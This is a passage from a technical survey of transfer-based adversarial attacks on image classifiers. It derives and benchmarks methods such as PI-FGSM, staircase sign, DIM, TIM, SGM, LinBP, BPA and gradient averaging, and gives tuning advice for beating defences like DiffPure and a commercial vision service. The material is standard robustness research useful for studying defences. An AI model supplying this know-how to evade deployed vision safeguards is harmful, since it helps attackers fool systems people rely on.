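Clipping throws away whatever part of a step would take a pixel beyond the budget. *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (2020) puts this excess to use. Its attack, PI-FGSM, multiplies the step size by an amplification factor β, which makes pixels overflow early, and keeps a running total a of the noise before clipping. With s for the sign of the current gradient, each step computes:

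c = aₜ + βα · s

C = max(|c| − ε, 0) · sign(c)

aₜ₊₁ = c + γ · sign(W ∗ C)

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + βα · s + γ · sign(W ∗ C))

C is the excess at each pixel. The convolution W ∗ C, where W is a uniform kernel, spreads this excess over a small square of neighbours, and γ sets how far the attack then moves them. With ten steps and β = 5, each step is 8 levels, so a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit of 16 after two steps. The third step would take it to 24, and the attack uses the excess of 8 to move the surrounding pixels in the same direction.

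The resulting noise forms small patches of one sign. A convolutional filter reads a small neighbourhood at a time, so a patch can push its output in one direction, whereas scattered changes partly cancel. A patch should also be harder to remove than noise that alternates from pixel to pixel. The 2026 results fit both explanations. Against DiffPure, PI-FGSM succeeds on 38.3% of images and MI-FGSM on 13.3%. Against HGD, a defence that removes noise with a neural network, the rates are 35.3% and 17.9%. Of the four vision transformers, PI-FGSM does slightly better than MI-FGSM on ViT but worse on the other three, with 20.6% on Swin compared with 28.1% for MI-FGSM.

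PI-FGSM also needs careful tuning, and without it may perform much worse than the published results. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) reports that enlarging the kernel from 3 to 5 pixels lowered targeted success on a held-out ResNet-50 by about 20.2%. An amplification factor of 20 worked best for most surrogates when the victim had standard training.

### Weighting pixels by the size of their gradient

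All the attacks above still move every pixel by the sign of something, so an entry of 0.001 has the same effect as an entry of 10. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, restore some of the lost information. At each step the method

1. computes the gradient as usual,
2. ranks its entries by absolute value and divides them into K groups of equal size,
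3. gives the groups, from smallest to largest, the weights 1/K, 3/K, 5/K and so on up to 2 − 1/K,
4. multiplies the sign of each entry by the weight of its group.

The update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · Wₜ ⊙ sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

where Wₜ holds the weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The weights average 1, so before clipping the average change is the same size as with the plain sign. Setting K = 1 gives the plain sign back.

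In the linear example, the surrogate's weights are (2, −3, −0.5, 1). With K = 4 each input is its own group. Input 3 has the smallest gradient and gets the weight 1/4, followed by input 4 with 3/4, input 1 with 5/4 and input 2 with 7/4. Ten steps of ε/10 would change the four inputs by 1.25ε, −1.75ε, −0.25ε and 0.75ε. Clipping stops the first two at the limit. The victim, whose weights are (3, −2, 1, 1), then sees its score move by

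3ε + 2ε − 0.25ε + 0.75ε = 5.5ε

instead of the 5ε that the plain sign achieves. Input 3, where the surrogate has the wrong sign, now costs the attacker 0.25ε rather than ε. That saving outweighs the 0.25ε lost on input 4.

The example favours the staircase because the wrong sign is on the smallest gradient. If all four signs had been right, the staircase would have moved the score by 6ε and the plain sign by 7ε. The method in effect relies on the assumption that a surrogate's small gradients have the wrong sign more often than its large ones.

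Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used K = 64, after finding that success levelled off around that value. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between the surrogate gradient and the update rose from 0.64 with the plain sign to 0.84. They didn't aim for a similarity of 1 because following the surrogate too closely could take the image further from what fools the victim. More importantly, the similarity between the update and the victim's gradient rose by 37.8% on average.

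The abstract reports gains of 5.1 and 12.8 percentage points, both for targeted attacks at ε = 16 with 20 steps and several surrogates at once. The 5.1-point gain is an average over ten attacks, computed on three surrogates and tested on a held-out network with standard training. Plain I-FGSM rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%, and most of the improvement came from attacks that also transform the image. The 12.8-point gain is for defended victims and eight or nine surrogates, though the paper's detailed results average closer to 12.

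An appendix covers untargeted attacks with ten steps and one surrogate, the setting closest to the 2026 benchmark. There, the staircase improved six attacks by an average of 8.2 points. Across the four surrogates, it raised I-FGSM from 24.1% to 33.2%, but MI-FGSM, which already uses momentum, only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Momentum alone helped far more than the staircase alone.

### Dropping the sign altogether

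Cheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the staircase, attack the same flaw with a different argument. To a first approximation, a step δ raises the loss by

‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · cos(δ, g)

where g is now the current gradient, ‖·‖ is the L2 norm and the last factor is the cosine of the angle between them. A sign step is long but points partly in the wrong direction. Their Fast Gradient Non-sign Method uses the gradient itself, stretched to the length of the sign vector. The cosine is then 1 and the length is unchanged, so the loss should rise faster.

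This is consistent with the earlier result that FGSM's sign step is the best possible step on a linear loss, because that result assumes no pixel may move more than α in one step. The budget limits only each pixel's total change, so an iterative attack can move some pixels by more than α early on. The advantage lasts until those pixels reach the limit and clipping changes the direction again.

A second version lets the length of the step vary. It sorts the gradient's entries by magnitude, picks the one at rank r from the bottom, and scales the whole gradient so that the corresponding pixel value changes by exactly α. Pixel values with larger gradients change proportionally more. For 299 × 299 images, Cheng and colleagues chose r = 120,000, about 45% of the way up the ranking, against networks with standard training, and r = 200,000 against adversarially trained ones.

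On the linear example the four rules give these results after clipping, with r = 2 for the adaptive scale:

| Rule | Change to inputs 1 to 4, in units of ε | Surrogate's score | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 6.50ε | 5.00ε |
| Staircase, K = 4 | 1, −1, −0.25, 0.75 | 5.88ε | 5.50ε |
| Non-sign, fixed scale | 1, −1, −0.26, 0.53 | 5.66ε | 5.26ε |
| Non-sign, adaptive scale | 1, −1, −0.50, 1 | 6.25ε | 5.50ε |

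All three alternatives do worse than the sign on the surrogate and better on the victim. On real networks the effect depends heavily on whether the base attack already uses momentum. The following success rates average the results of Cheng and colleagues over four surrogates, each tested on four other networks with standard training:

| Rule | Without momentum (%) | With momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|
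| Sign | 27.7 | 56.6 |
| Non-sign, fixed scale | 37.5 | 55.4 |
| Non-sign, adaptive scale | 46.5 | 60.0 |

Without momentum, the fixed scale gains almost ten points even though it makes the perturbation slightly smaller, which is good evidence that direction matters as well as size. With momentum, it loses a point. Cheng and colleagues attribute the loss to clipping. Accumulated gradients keep pushing the same pixels, and by the tenth step 15% of the noise values exceed the limit, compared with 0.8% without momentum. The adaptive scale still helps with momentum, but its gain shrinks from 18.8 points to 3.4.

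Choosing r also takes computation that is easy to overlook. Cheng and colleagues tried values at intervals of 500 over a range of 268,203, which requires more than 500 runs for each attack. For I-FGSM on 1,000 images, that is over five million gradient evaluations. They also chose r by its success on networks that appear again in the main results, so the gains on an unfamiliar victim are probably somewhat smaller than those published.

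*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also replaces the sign. It takes the logarithm of each gradient's size, standardises the results and scales them to between 0 and 1. This rescaling adds almost no computation, but the full attack also averages gradients over sampled points. Its 53.9% in the 2026 benchmark therefore belongs with the results of methods that need more computation, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the rescaling.

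### Changing the loss during the attack

Another free change is to alter what the gradient measures. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, work with Auto-PGD, an iterative white-box attack that adjusts its own step size. It normally uses one loss throughout, either cross-entropy or the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

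DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The z values are the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities. The maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves DLR unchanged, so large scores alone don't weaken the attack. Cross-entropy does change with the scale of the scores, but it gives strong gradients at the start.

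The simplest hybrid uses cross-entropy in the initialisation phase and DLR in the main loop. An improved version also takes a few preliminary steps using targeted DLR with its sign reversed, which pushes the image away from the class currently ranked tenth. It switches to ordinary DLR once the tenth-ranked class stops changing for most images.

A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks still classified 70.28% of images correctly after the cross-entropy attack and 68.23% after the DLR attack. The simple hybrid lowered accuracy to 67.67% and the improved hybrid to 67.44%. These attacks all took about 275 seconds. An attack that tries several target classes in turn lowered accuracy to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. The simple hybrid beat plain DLR on all twelve combinations of network and dataset, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Reversing the order of the losses was worse than plain DLR wherever the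 paper tested it.

These are all white-box results. Al-Najjar and Jelasity didn't test transfer, and an attack that is stronger on one network can transfer worse to others, as I-FGSM does. Switching losses requires no extra gradients, but there is no direct evidence yet that it would improve transfer.

### How much the free changes are worth

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests most of these attacks in the same setting. The last column leaves out the result on ResNet-50, the surrogate.

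| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Average of all 13 (%) | Average without ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM with staircase | 10 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| AI-FGTM | 10 | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| PI-FGSM | 10 | 44.7 | 40.2 |
| GI-FGSM | 15 | 44.7 | 40.1 |

When ResNet-50 is left out, the staircase beats I-FGSM by four points but still trails FGSM, which uses a single gradient, by three. The benchmark tests the staircase only without momentum. It would make sense for an attacker to combine the two, and the 2021 appendix suggests that adding the staircase to MI-FGSM would gain about two points.

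AI-FGTM is a clearer example of a change that needs no extra gradients but doesn't help. It does worse than MI-FGSM on all twelve victims, though by only 0.1 points on three of them. It borrows from Adam, an optimiser widely used in training, and keeps one total, m, of past gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then moves each pixel in proportion to tanh(λ · m/√v), where λ is a constant and tanh is a smooth version of the sign. This doesn't restore the gradients' relative sizes. After one step, m/√v has the same size at every pixel, because the gradient's size cancels out and leaves only its sign. In later steps, the ratio reflects how consistently a pixel's gradient has kept its sign, and the attack moves pixels with less consistent gradients less.

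Wang and colleagues criticise AI-FGTM for failing to beat variance tuning, an attack that needs far more computation. Plain momentum is the fairer comparison because it needs the same amount of computation as AI-FGTM, and AI-FGTM doesn't beat it either.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. Zhang, Yao and Wang tried schedules that make the early steps larger, reasoning that gradients near the original image transfer best. One schedule shrinks the steps exponentially, so that the first uses 63% of the budget. It raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 55.6% to 59.9%, a larger gain than switching to NI-FGSM gave, but lowered PI-FGSM's from 60.2% to 52.1%. They also attacked 100 images on Google's commercial vision service with each of five methods, including I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. The average success rate was 23.6% with the usual settings, and changing only those settings raised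 it by 11.6 percentage points.

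## Transforming the image once or altering the backward pass

Momentum, the staircase and the other update rules determine how an attacker uses a gradient. An attacker can also try to compute a better gradient, still with only one evaluation per step, by either changing the image slightly before each evaluation or changing how the gradient flows back through the surrogate. The 2026 benchmark adds both kinds of change to MI-FGSM, so MI-FGSM is the base attack for most of the comparisons below.

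### A random resize before each step

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, introduced the Diverse Inputs Method (DIM). At each step, with probability p, the attack

1. enlarges the 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 329 × 329,
2. pads it with zeros, placed at random, to 330 × 330,
3. computes the gradient of the loss on this new image,
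4. carries that gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels.

Otherwise it computes the gradient on the image as it stands. The update is the same as before in either case.

Resizing and padding act like data augmentation in training. A perturbation that fools the surrogate only at exact pixel positions gains little from the next step, because the pixels have moved. Each step uses only one version of the image, but momentum accumulates gradients from many versions over the course of the attack. Other attacks average gradients over many transformed copies within each step, which multiplies the number of gradient evaluations.

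With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 15, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 14.8% of images, and DIM raised this to 35.5%. When both attacks used momentum, DIM raised the rate from 36.6% to 63.9%. Gains on adversarially trained networks were much smaller, for example from 8.9% to 14.3% with momentum. A higher transformation probability p increased the success rate on models not used as surrogates and slightly reduced it on the surrogates.

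Plain I-FGSM transfers worse as steps are added, but DIM without momentum kept improving on the held-out network when Xie and colleagues attacked six networks at once and raised the number of steps from 15 to 31. This is good evidence that the random resizing reduces overfitting to the surrogates.

On six systems from the 2017 NIPS competition, DIM with momentum had an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM. This headline result understates the method, because three of the six were networks that the attacker had used as surrogates, and DIM did slightly worse on those. On the other three, the competition's top defences, the average rose from 35.7% with MI-FGSM to 51.4% with DIM. The largest gain, 24 points, came against a defence that itself randomly resizes and pads the image, so part of the improvement comes from using the same transformation in the attack.

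DIM adds no gradient evaluations, but a 330 × 330 image has 22% more pixels than a 299 × 299 one. If a convolutional network processes the image at the larger size, each transformed step takes about 22% more arithmetic. The average increase is about 11% at the usual transformation probability of p = 0.5. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) describes a version that avoids the extra arithmetic by shrinking the image and padding it back to its original size. The same paper reports that DIM's benefit breaks down if the surrogate is a robust network, and that the resizing causes most of the harm. An attacker who switches to an adversarially trained surrogate should therefore also test the attack without DIM.

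### Blurring the gradient instead of shifting the image

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) sought a perturbation that still works when the image moves by a few pixels. Finding one directly requires heavy computation, so their Translation-Invariant Method (TIM) uses a shortcut. They had found that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation tied closely to the regions the surrogate relies on most would fail against them.

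Let Tᵢⱼ shift an image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, with each shift at most k. The attack maximises a weighted sum of losses over all the shifted images:

Σ wᵢⱼ · L(f(Tᵢⱼ(x)), y)

Write g(x) for the gradient of the ordinary loss at x. By the chain rule, the gradient of one term is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back into place. The whole gradient is therefore

Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(g(Tᵢⱼ(x)))

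For k = 7 this takes 15 × 15 = 225 gradient evaluations per step, or 2,250 over ten steps. The shortcut is to assume that a small shift barely changes the gradient, so that g(Tᵢⱼ(x)) ≈ g(x). Every term then contains the same g(x), moved by a different amount:

Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(g(x)) = W ∗ g(x)

Adding up weighted, shifted copies of one array is a convolution, so the attacker computes one gradient and blurs it with a kernel W that holds the weights. The attacker applies the blur before adding momentum and taking the sign. With a 15 × 15 kernel on a 224 × 224 colour image, the blur takes about 34 million multiply-and-add operations, less than half a percent of the computation for one gradient evaluation on ResNet-50.

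For example, suppose four neighbouring entries in a one-dimensional gradient are 3, −1, 2 and 1, with zeros on either side, and the kernel is (¼, ½, ¼). The blurred entries are 1.25, 0.75, 1 and 1. The negative entry becomes positive, like its neighbours, so all four pixels now move in the same direction. The noise forms smooth patches, as it does with PI-FGSM.

The derivation has a weak point. Dong, Pang and colleagues justify the assumption by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, and they checked on four networks that the average loss hardly changes for shifts of up to ten pixels. But if a shift left the loss unchanged for every image, the shifted and unshifted losses would also have the same gradient with respect to x, and averaging over shifts would return g(x) without any blur. The shortcut is valid only if the gradient stays at the same pixels when the object moves,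 and testing loss values can't confirm this. It is safer to treat TIM as a filter that removes fine detail from the gradient, and to judge it by its results.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding TIM raised the average success rate against eight defences from 14.5% to 29.5% for MI-FGSM and from 19.7% to 41.1% for DIM. A kernel that gives less weight to larger shifts worked better than a uniform one, and success stopped improving beyond a kernel size of 15 × 15.

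In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TIM's average of 38.8% is barely above MI-FGSM's 38.3%, but the two attacks succeed on different victims:

| Success rate (%) on | MI-FGSM | TIM |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 46.9 |
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 28.1 | 19.0 |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| HGD (removes noise with a network) | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 | 32.5 |
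| NRP (another purifying network) | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 32.3 |

TIM more than doubles the success rate against DiffPure, probably because smooth noise survives cleaning better than fine noise. It does worse on most ordinary networks. Kernel size may partly explain this, since Dong, Pang and colleagues used a 15 × 15 kernel only against defences and switched to 7 × 7 for normally trained networks. The benchmark tests one set of TIM images on every victim, so it uses the same kernel for defences and ordinary networks.

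### Backpropagation through a residual block

The second approach edits the backward pass. A ResNet is a chain of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

z′ = z + r(z)

The skip connection carries z forward unchanged, while the residual branch r contains convolutions and ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs.

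Take a toy block with two inputs, a and b:

a′ = a + 2 · ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a − 2b)

b′ = b

Suppose that a = b = 1 and that the loss rises by 1 for each unit of a′ or b′. The first ReLU receives 1 and has derivative 1. The second receives −1 and has derivative 0, so it drops out. Ordinary backpropagation gives

- for a: 1 + 2 · 2 = 5
- for b: 1 + 2 · (−1) = −1

The leading 1 in each line comes through the skip connection and the rest through the residual branch. The next three methods change only these two sums and leave the forward pass unchanged. The result is no longer the true gradient of the surrogate's loss, which is acceptable because the attacker's target is a different network.

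### Turning down the residual branch

*Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that gradients from the skip connections transfer better than those from the residual branches. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the victim, I-FGSM succeeded on 52.5% of images. When the gradient bypassed the last two residual branches, the rate rose to 62.1%.

Their Skip Gradient Method (SGM) multiplies the gradient by a decay factor γ whenever it passes back through a residual branch. With γ = 0.2, the toy block gives 1 + 0.2 · 4 = 1.8 for a and 1 + 0.2 · (−2) = 0.6 for b. The gradient for b changes from negative to positive because the skip connection now outweighs the branch. In a real network the factor compounds, so a path through three residual branches has weight 0.2³ = 0.008, while the path that uses only skip connections has weight 1. Wu and colleagues believe that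 the skip connections carry low-level information that different networks share.

The experiments used ten-step PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, on eight surrogates, with γ = 0.5 throughout and Inception-v3 as the victim. SGM raised the success rate from 22.8% to 36.7% for ResNet-50 and from 36.0% to 65.5% for DenseNet-201, which has far more skip connections. For ResNet-18, which has few, the gain was under six percentage points.

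The best γ was about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. It depended much more on the surrogate than on the victim, so an attacker can tune it on local models without any queries. SGM also combines well with other methods. Against adversarially trained victims, TIM beat SGM when each was used alone, and combining them worked better than either.

### Ignoring or smoothing the ReLU

In the toy block, the second ReLU blocks the gradient completely because its input is negative. Linear Backpropagation (LinBP) lets the gradient through as if the ReLU weren't there. Guo, Li and Chen arrived at LinBP in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) by testing the old idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks are close to linear.

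They first deleted the ReLUs in the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. On one victim, I-FGSM's success rate rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, although the surrogate had become a worse classifier. Retraining the altered network for the best number of epochs raised the rate to 91.4%. Then they restored the original network and ignored the ReLUs only in the backward pass, which gave a rate of 91.6% without retraining. Objections to the linear account as a description of how networks behave still stand, but treating the surrogate as more linear helps the attack.

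Setting both ReLU derivatives to 1 changes the residual part of the toy gradient from (4, −2) to (3, 0), and the total becomes 4 for a and 1 for b. On a ResNet, LinBP then rescales the residual part to its original length. The edit shortened it from √20 ≈ 4.47 to 3, so the scale factor is 1.49 and the final gradient is 5.47 for a and 1 for b. Without rescaling, the balance between the residual branch and the skip connection could shift in an unwanted direction.

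Guo and colleagues say LinBP takes less computation than ordinary backpropagation because it skips some ReLUs. This is plausible for the VGG-19 they were discussing, but on a ResNet, computing the scale factor requires the residual gradient both with and without the ReLU's zeros, so part of each edited block has to run backwards twice. They edit the last eight of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, which adds some computation, but well below one gradient evaluation.

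*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for LinBP's success. It proves that a simplified LinBP, with infinitely small steps and no sign operation or clipping, produces perturbations whose parts interact less, meaning their joint effect is closer to the sum of their separate effects. Real attacks use both the sign operation and clipping, so the proof applies to them only loosely.

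LinBP treats an input of −0.1 and one of −10 alike. The Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), from Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, uses a derivative that still depends on the input. In place of the ReLU's step from 0 to 1, it takes the derivative of SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU:

σ(z) · (1 + z · (1 − σ(z))), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

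This is 0.93 at z = 1 and 0.07 at z = −1. The toy gradient becomes 1 + 4 · 0.93 − 0.07 = 4.64 for a and 1 − 2 · 0.93 + 2 · 0.07 = −0.71 for b, close to the ordinary values of 5 and −1. The effect is stronger when z is nearer zero. If a = b = 0.4, the ordinary gradient is still 5 and −1, but BPA gives 3.47 and 0.22.

BPA also changes max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window. Ordinarily the whole gradient goes to that value, but BPA divides it among all the values in the window. Each value z gets a share proportional to eᵗᶻ, where t sets how strongly the largest value dominates. For a window holding 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and t = 10, the shares are about 73%, 27%, 0.5% and 0.02%. The second-largest value on the surrogate, if it is close to the largest, could easily be the largest on another network, so it makes sense to send gradient to both.

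Wang, Tong and He tested these edits on ResNet-50 with ten steps and ε = 8, half the usual budget. The averages below are over nine victims, three of them adversarially trained:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 26.9 |
| with BPA's max-pooling rule only | 10 | 34.4 |
| with SGM | 10 | 34.8 |
| with LinBP | 10 | 35.8 |
| with BPA's ReLU rule only | 10 | 40.1 |
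| Variance tuning | about 210 | 41.2 |
| MI-FGSM with BPA | 10 | 47.0 |
| MI-FGSM with BPA and SGM | 10 | 53.5 |
| Variance tuning with BPA | about 210 | 53.5 |

ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, and changing that layer's derivative alone gains 7.6 points. Once BPA is in place, adding SGM, which needs a single multiplication, helps as much as adding variance tuning, which needs 200 more gradients. BPA also helps targeted attacks, raising the average success rate of 300-step PGD from 1.3% to 9.8%.

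### The five methods in the 2026 benchmark

The setting is the same as before, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten attack steps. The last two columns split the twelve other victims into those with standard training and those with a defence.

| Attack | All 13 (%) | Without ResNet-50 (%) | Seven standard networks (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
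| TIM | 38.8 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| SGM | 46.5 | 42.1 | 47.2 | 34.9 |
| LinBP | 46.6 | 42.1 | 48.5 | 33.2 |
| DIM | 49.6 | 45.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| BPA | 66.5 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 51.9 |

DIM beats both SGM and LinBP and is the simplest of the three to add to an existing attack. It also does slightly better than TIM on the defences as a group, mostly because of its results against HGD, although TIM is well ahead against DiffPure. BPA does far better than all of these, with an average excluding the surrogate that is 31 points above MI-FGSM's and 15 above that of variance tuning, which needs far more gradients.

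Xiaosen Wang is the first author of both the BPA paper and the benchmark, so their results aren't independent confirmation of each other. The methods rank in the same order in both, and SGM and LinBP are about equal when both use momentum and ten steps. LinBP had a much larger lead over SGM in its own paper, where the ImageNet attacks ran for 300 steps without momentum. An attacker with a small compute budget should expect the smaller difference.

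None of the five original papers gives a running time in its main text. Dong, Pang and colleagues describe the computational complexity as similar, and Wu and colleagues say that SGM has no overhead. The operation counts support both statements, but actual times depend on the code. For instance, BPA needs the negative values that enter each edited ReLU. Many networks overwrite those values to save memory, so an attacker using BPA must store them, which slightly raises peak memory.

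### What the surrogate has to allow

DIM and TIM need only the surrogate's input gradient. To edit the backward pass, the attacker must also have the network's source code, or at least a version whose layers can be replaced, and must know where the residual branches and ReLUs are. A compiled model that returns only a loss and an input gradient is enough for MI-FGSM but not for SGM, LinBP or BPA.

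Each edit also suits only some architectures. SGM does nothing for VGG, which has no skip connections. BPA uses t = 10 for ResNet-50 but t = 1 for VGG-19. LinBP depends on the layer where the editing starts and on the surrogate. In targeted attacks at ε = 16, Guo and colleagues found that LinBP raised average success on other networks from 0.2% to 6.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average stayed below 0.4%, and success on Inception-v3 itself fell from almost 100% to 4.3%. Untargeted attacks from Inception-v3 improved greatly, so it makes sense to test each combination of surrogate and goal on local models first.

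### Edits for vision transformers

Wang, Tong and He acknowledge that BPA may not apply directly to transformers, which lack the layers it edits. A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers mix information between tokens, and its MLP layers then process each token separately. Several attacks edit the gradient at these points:

- PNAPA ignores the attention branch in the backward pass and randomly drops patches of the perturbation.
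- Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) scales down the gradient after attention and MLP layers and removes its most extreme entries.
- ATT scales the gradient separately in each layer to reduce its variance, and also drops patches.
- Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR), from 2025, works mainly on the forward pass. It diversifies the attention maps and steadies each token by mixing in its values from earlier steps.

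As Wang and colleagues describe them, TGR and FPR both work within the ordinary forward and backward pass, so neither adds gradient evaluations. FPR also has to store tokens between steps. For a transformer with 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, this takes about 0.6 MB per image for each layer whose tokens it stores.

The benchmark tests these attacks with ViT as the surrogate. The averages in the second column leave out ViT, and the last two columns cover only victims with standard training.

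| Attack | All 13 (%) | Without ViT (%) | Four convolutional networks (%) | Three other transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNAPA | 53.6 | 50.1 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| TGR | 61.7 | 58.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| FPR | 62.1 | 59.0 | 73.1 | 64.2 |
| ATT | 63.9 | 60.9 | 70.1 | 75.0 |

FPR and TGR perform almost equally well overall. FPR does better against convolutional networks and TGR against other transformers, so the choice depends on which type of model the attacker suspects the victim is. These figures can't be compared with MI-FGSM's 38.3%, which comes from a ResNet-50 surrogate. The benchmark's results for these attacks don't include plain MI-FGSM on ViT, so we can tell which edit works best but not how much any of them improves on MI-FGSM alone.

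## Averaging many gradients and reusing old ones

I-FGSM, momentum, DIM and BPA all compute one gradient per step. Another large group of attacks computes gradients at several points in each step and moves the image along their average. The points may be transformed copies of the image or random neighbours. With the usual 20 points per step, a ten-step attack computes 200 gradients instead of 10. Several recent attacks try to make these computations more effective by using gradients from earlier steps to choose the next points.

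### Why an average transfers better

The gradient at any single point combines a part s, which changes little from point to point, with noise that belongs to that exact point. Let r be the length of the noise. Averaging N gradients leaves s as it is. If the noise at different points is independent and perpendicular to s, the average shrinks it to r/√N, and the cosine similarity between the average and s is

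1/√(1 + r²/(N‖s‖²))

If the noise in one gradient is five times as long as s, the formula gives these values:

| Gradients per step | Evaluations over ten steps | Cosine similarity to s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.89 |

The first 19 extra gradients per step more than triple the similarity, while the next 80 raise it by only a third. On real networks the gains level off sooner, because gradients at neighbouring points share some noise. Spreading the points out makes the noise more independent, but if they are too far apart, s also changes.

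A better estimate of s improves transfer only if s also resembles the victim's gradient. This resemblance is plausible because details of the surrogate's gradient that vanish when the image changes slightly probably depend on the surrogate's particular weights. But it does not follow from the model, so it has to be tested on other networks.

### Averaging over transformed copies

If A₁ to Aₘ are transformations that leave the content of the image recognisable, the attack replaces the gradient with

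(1/m) Σ ∇ₓL(f(Aᵢ(x)), y)

and then applies momentum and the sign as usual. DIM is the case m = 1, with a new random transformation at each step.

Lin and colleagues introduced the Scale-Invariant Method (SIM) in the same 2019 paper as NI-FGSM. SIM scales the image's brightness, not its size. With five copies, it divides the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. By the chain rule, the darkest copy's gradient with respect to the original pixels is also divided by 16, so darker copies tend to contribute less.

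Admix adds a small portion of an image from another class to each copy. An attacker who mixes in three such images and uses five brightness levels for each mixture needs 15 gradients per step. Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. OPS combines transformations with random perturbations, so it averages gradients over both transformed copies and neighbours.

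The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests these four attacks and DIM on top of MI-FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Average of all 13 (%) | Average without ResNet-50 (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 49.6 | 45.6 | 19.9 |
| SIM | 47.9 | 43.5 | 17.7 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 53.0 | 20.7 |
| BSR | 74.0 | 71.9 | 32.4 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

SIM uses several gradients per step and still does slightly worse than DIM, which uses one, so the choice of transformation can matter more than the number of copies. SIM's darkening leaves every edge in place, whereas BSR changes the layout of the whole picture.

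OPS has a much higher success rate than every other attack in this group, and its lead is largest against DiffPure. The benchmark gives the number of copies for each attack in its code, not beside the success rates, so the table doesn't show how much computation OPS uses to get that lead.

### Averaging over nearby points

The other kind of average uses random shifts uᵢ, each of which changes every pixel value by up to some radius ζ:

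(1/N) Σ ∇L(f(x + uᵢ), y)

Averaging the gradients estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean loss over the neighbourhood. A narrow peak hardly raises that mean, so the attack tends to climb broader peaks instead.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this plain average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With 20 random points per step, it fooled eight other networks on an average of 63.7% of images, compared with 28.6% for MI-FGSM, which used a twentieth as many gradients.

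Variance tuning, from 2021, uses its neighbours less directly. Let gₜ be the gradient at the image itself in step t, and mₜ the average over its neighbours. The attack uses

gₜ + (mₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₁)

and momentum adds up the results. With a decay factor of 1, and ignoring the rescaling of each term to equal size, most of the single-point gradients cancel, and the running total becomes

gₜ + m₀ + m₁ + … + mₜ₋₁

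The attack thus follows the averages from earlier steps plus one noisy gradient from the current image. Plain averaging avoids that noisy term and also uses the current neighbourhood, so it should transfer at least as well for the same computation. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, it did much better than variance tuning, which reached only 48.1%. The sampling radius may explain part of the gap, because their random points lie up to 32 levels away, compared with 24 in the usual settings for variance tuning.

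EMI-FGSM spaces its points evenly along a line through the image, in the direction of the previous step's average gradient ḡ:

ḡₜ = (1/N) Σ ∇L(f(xₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁), y)

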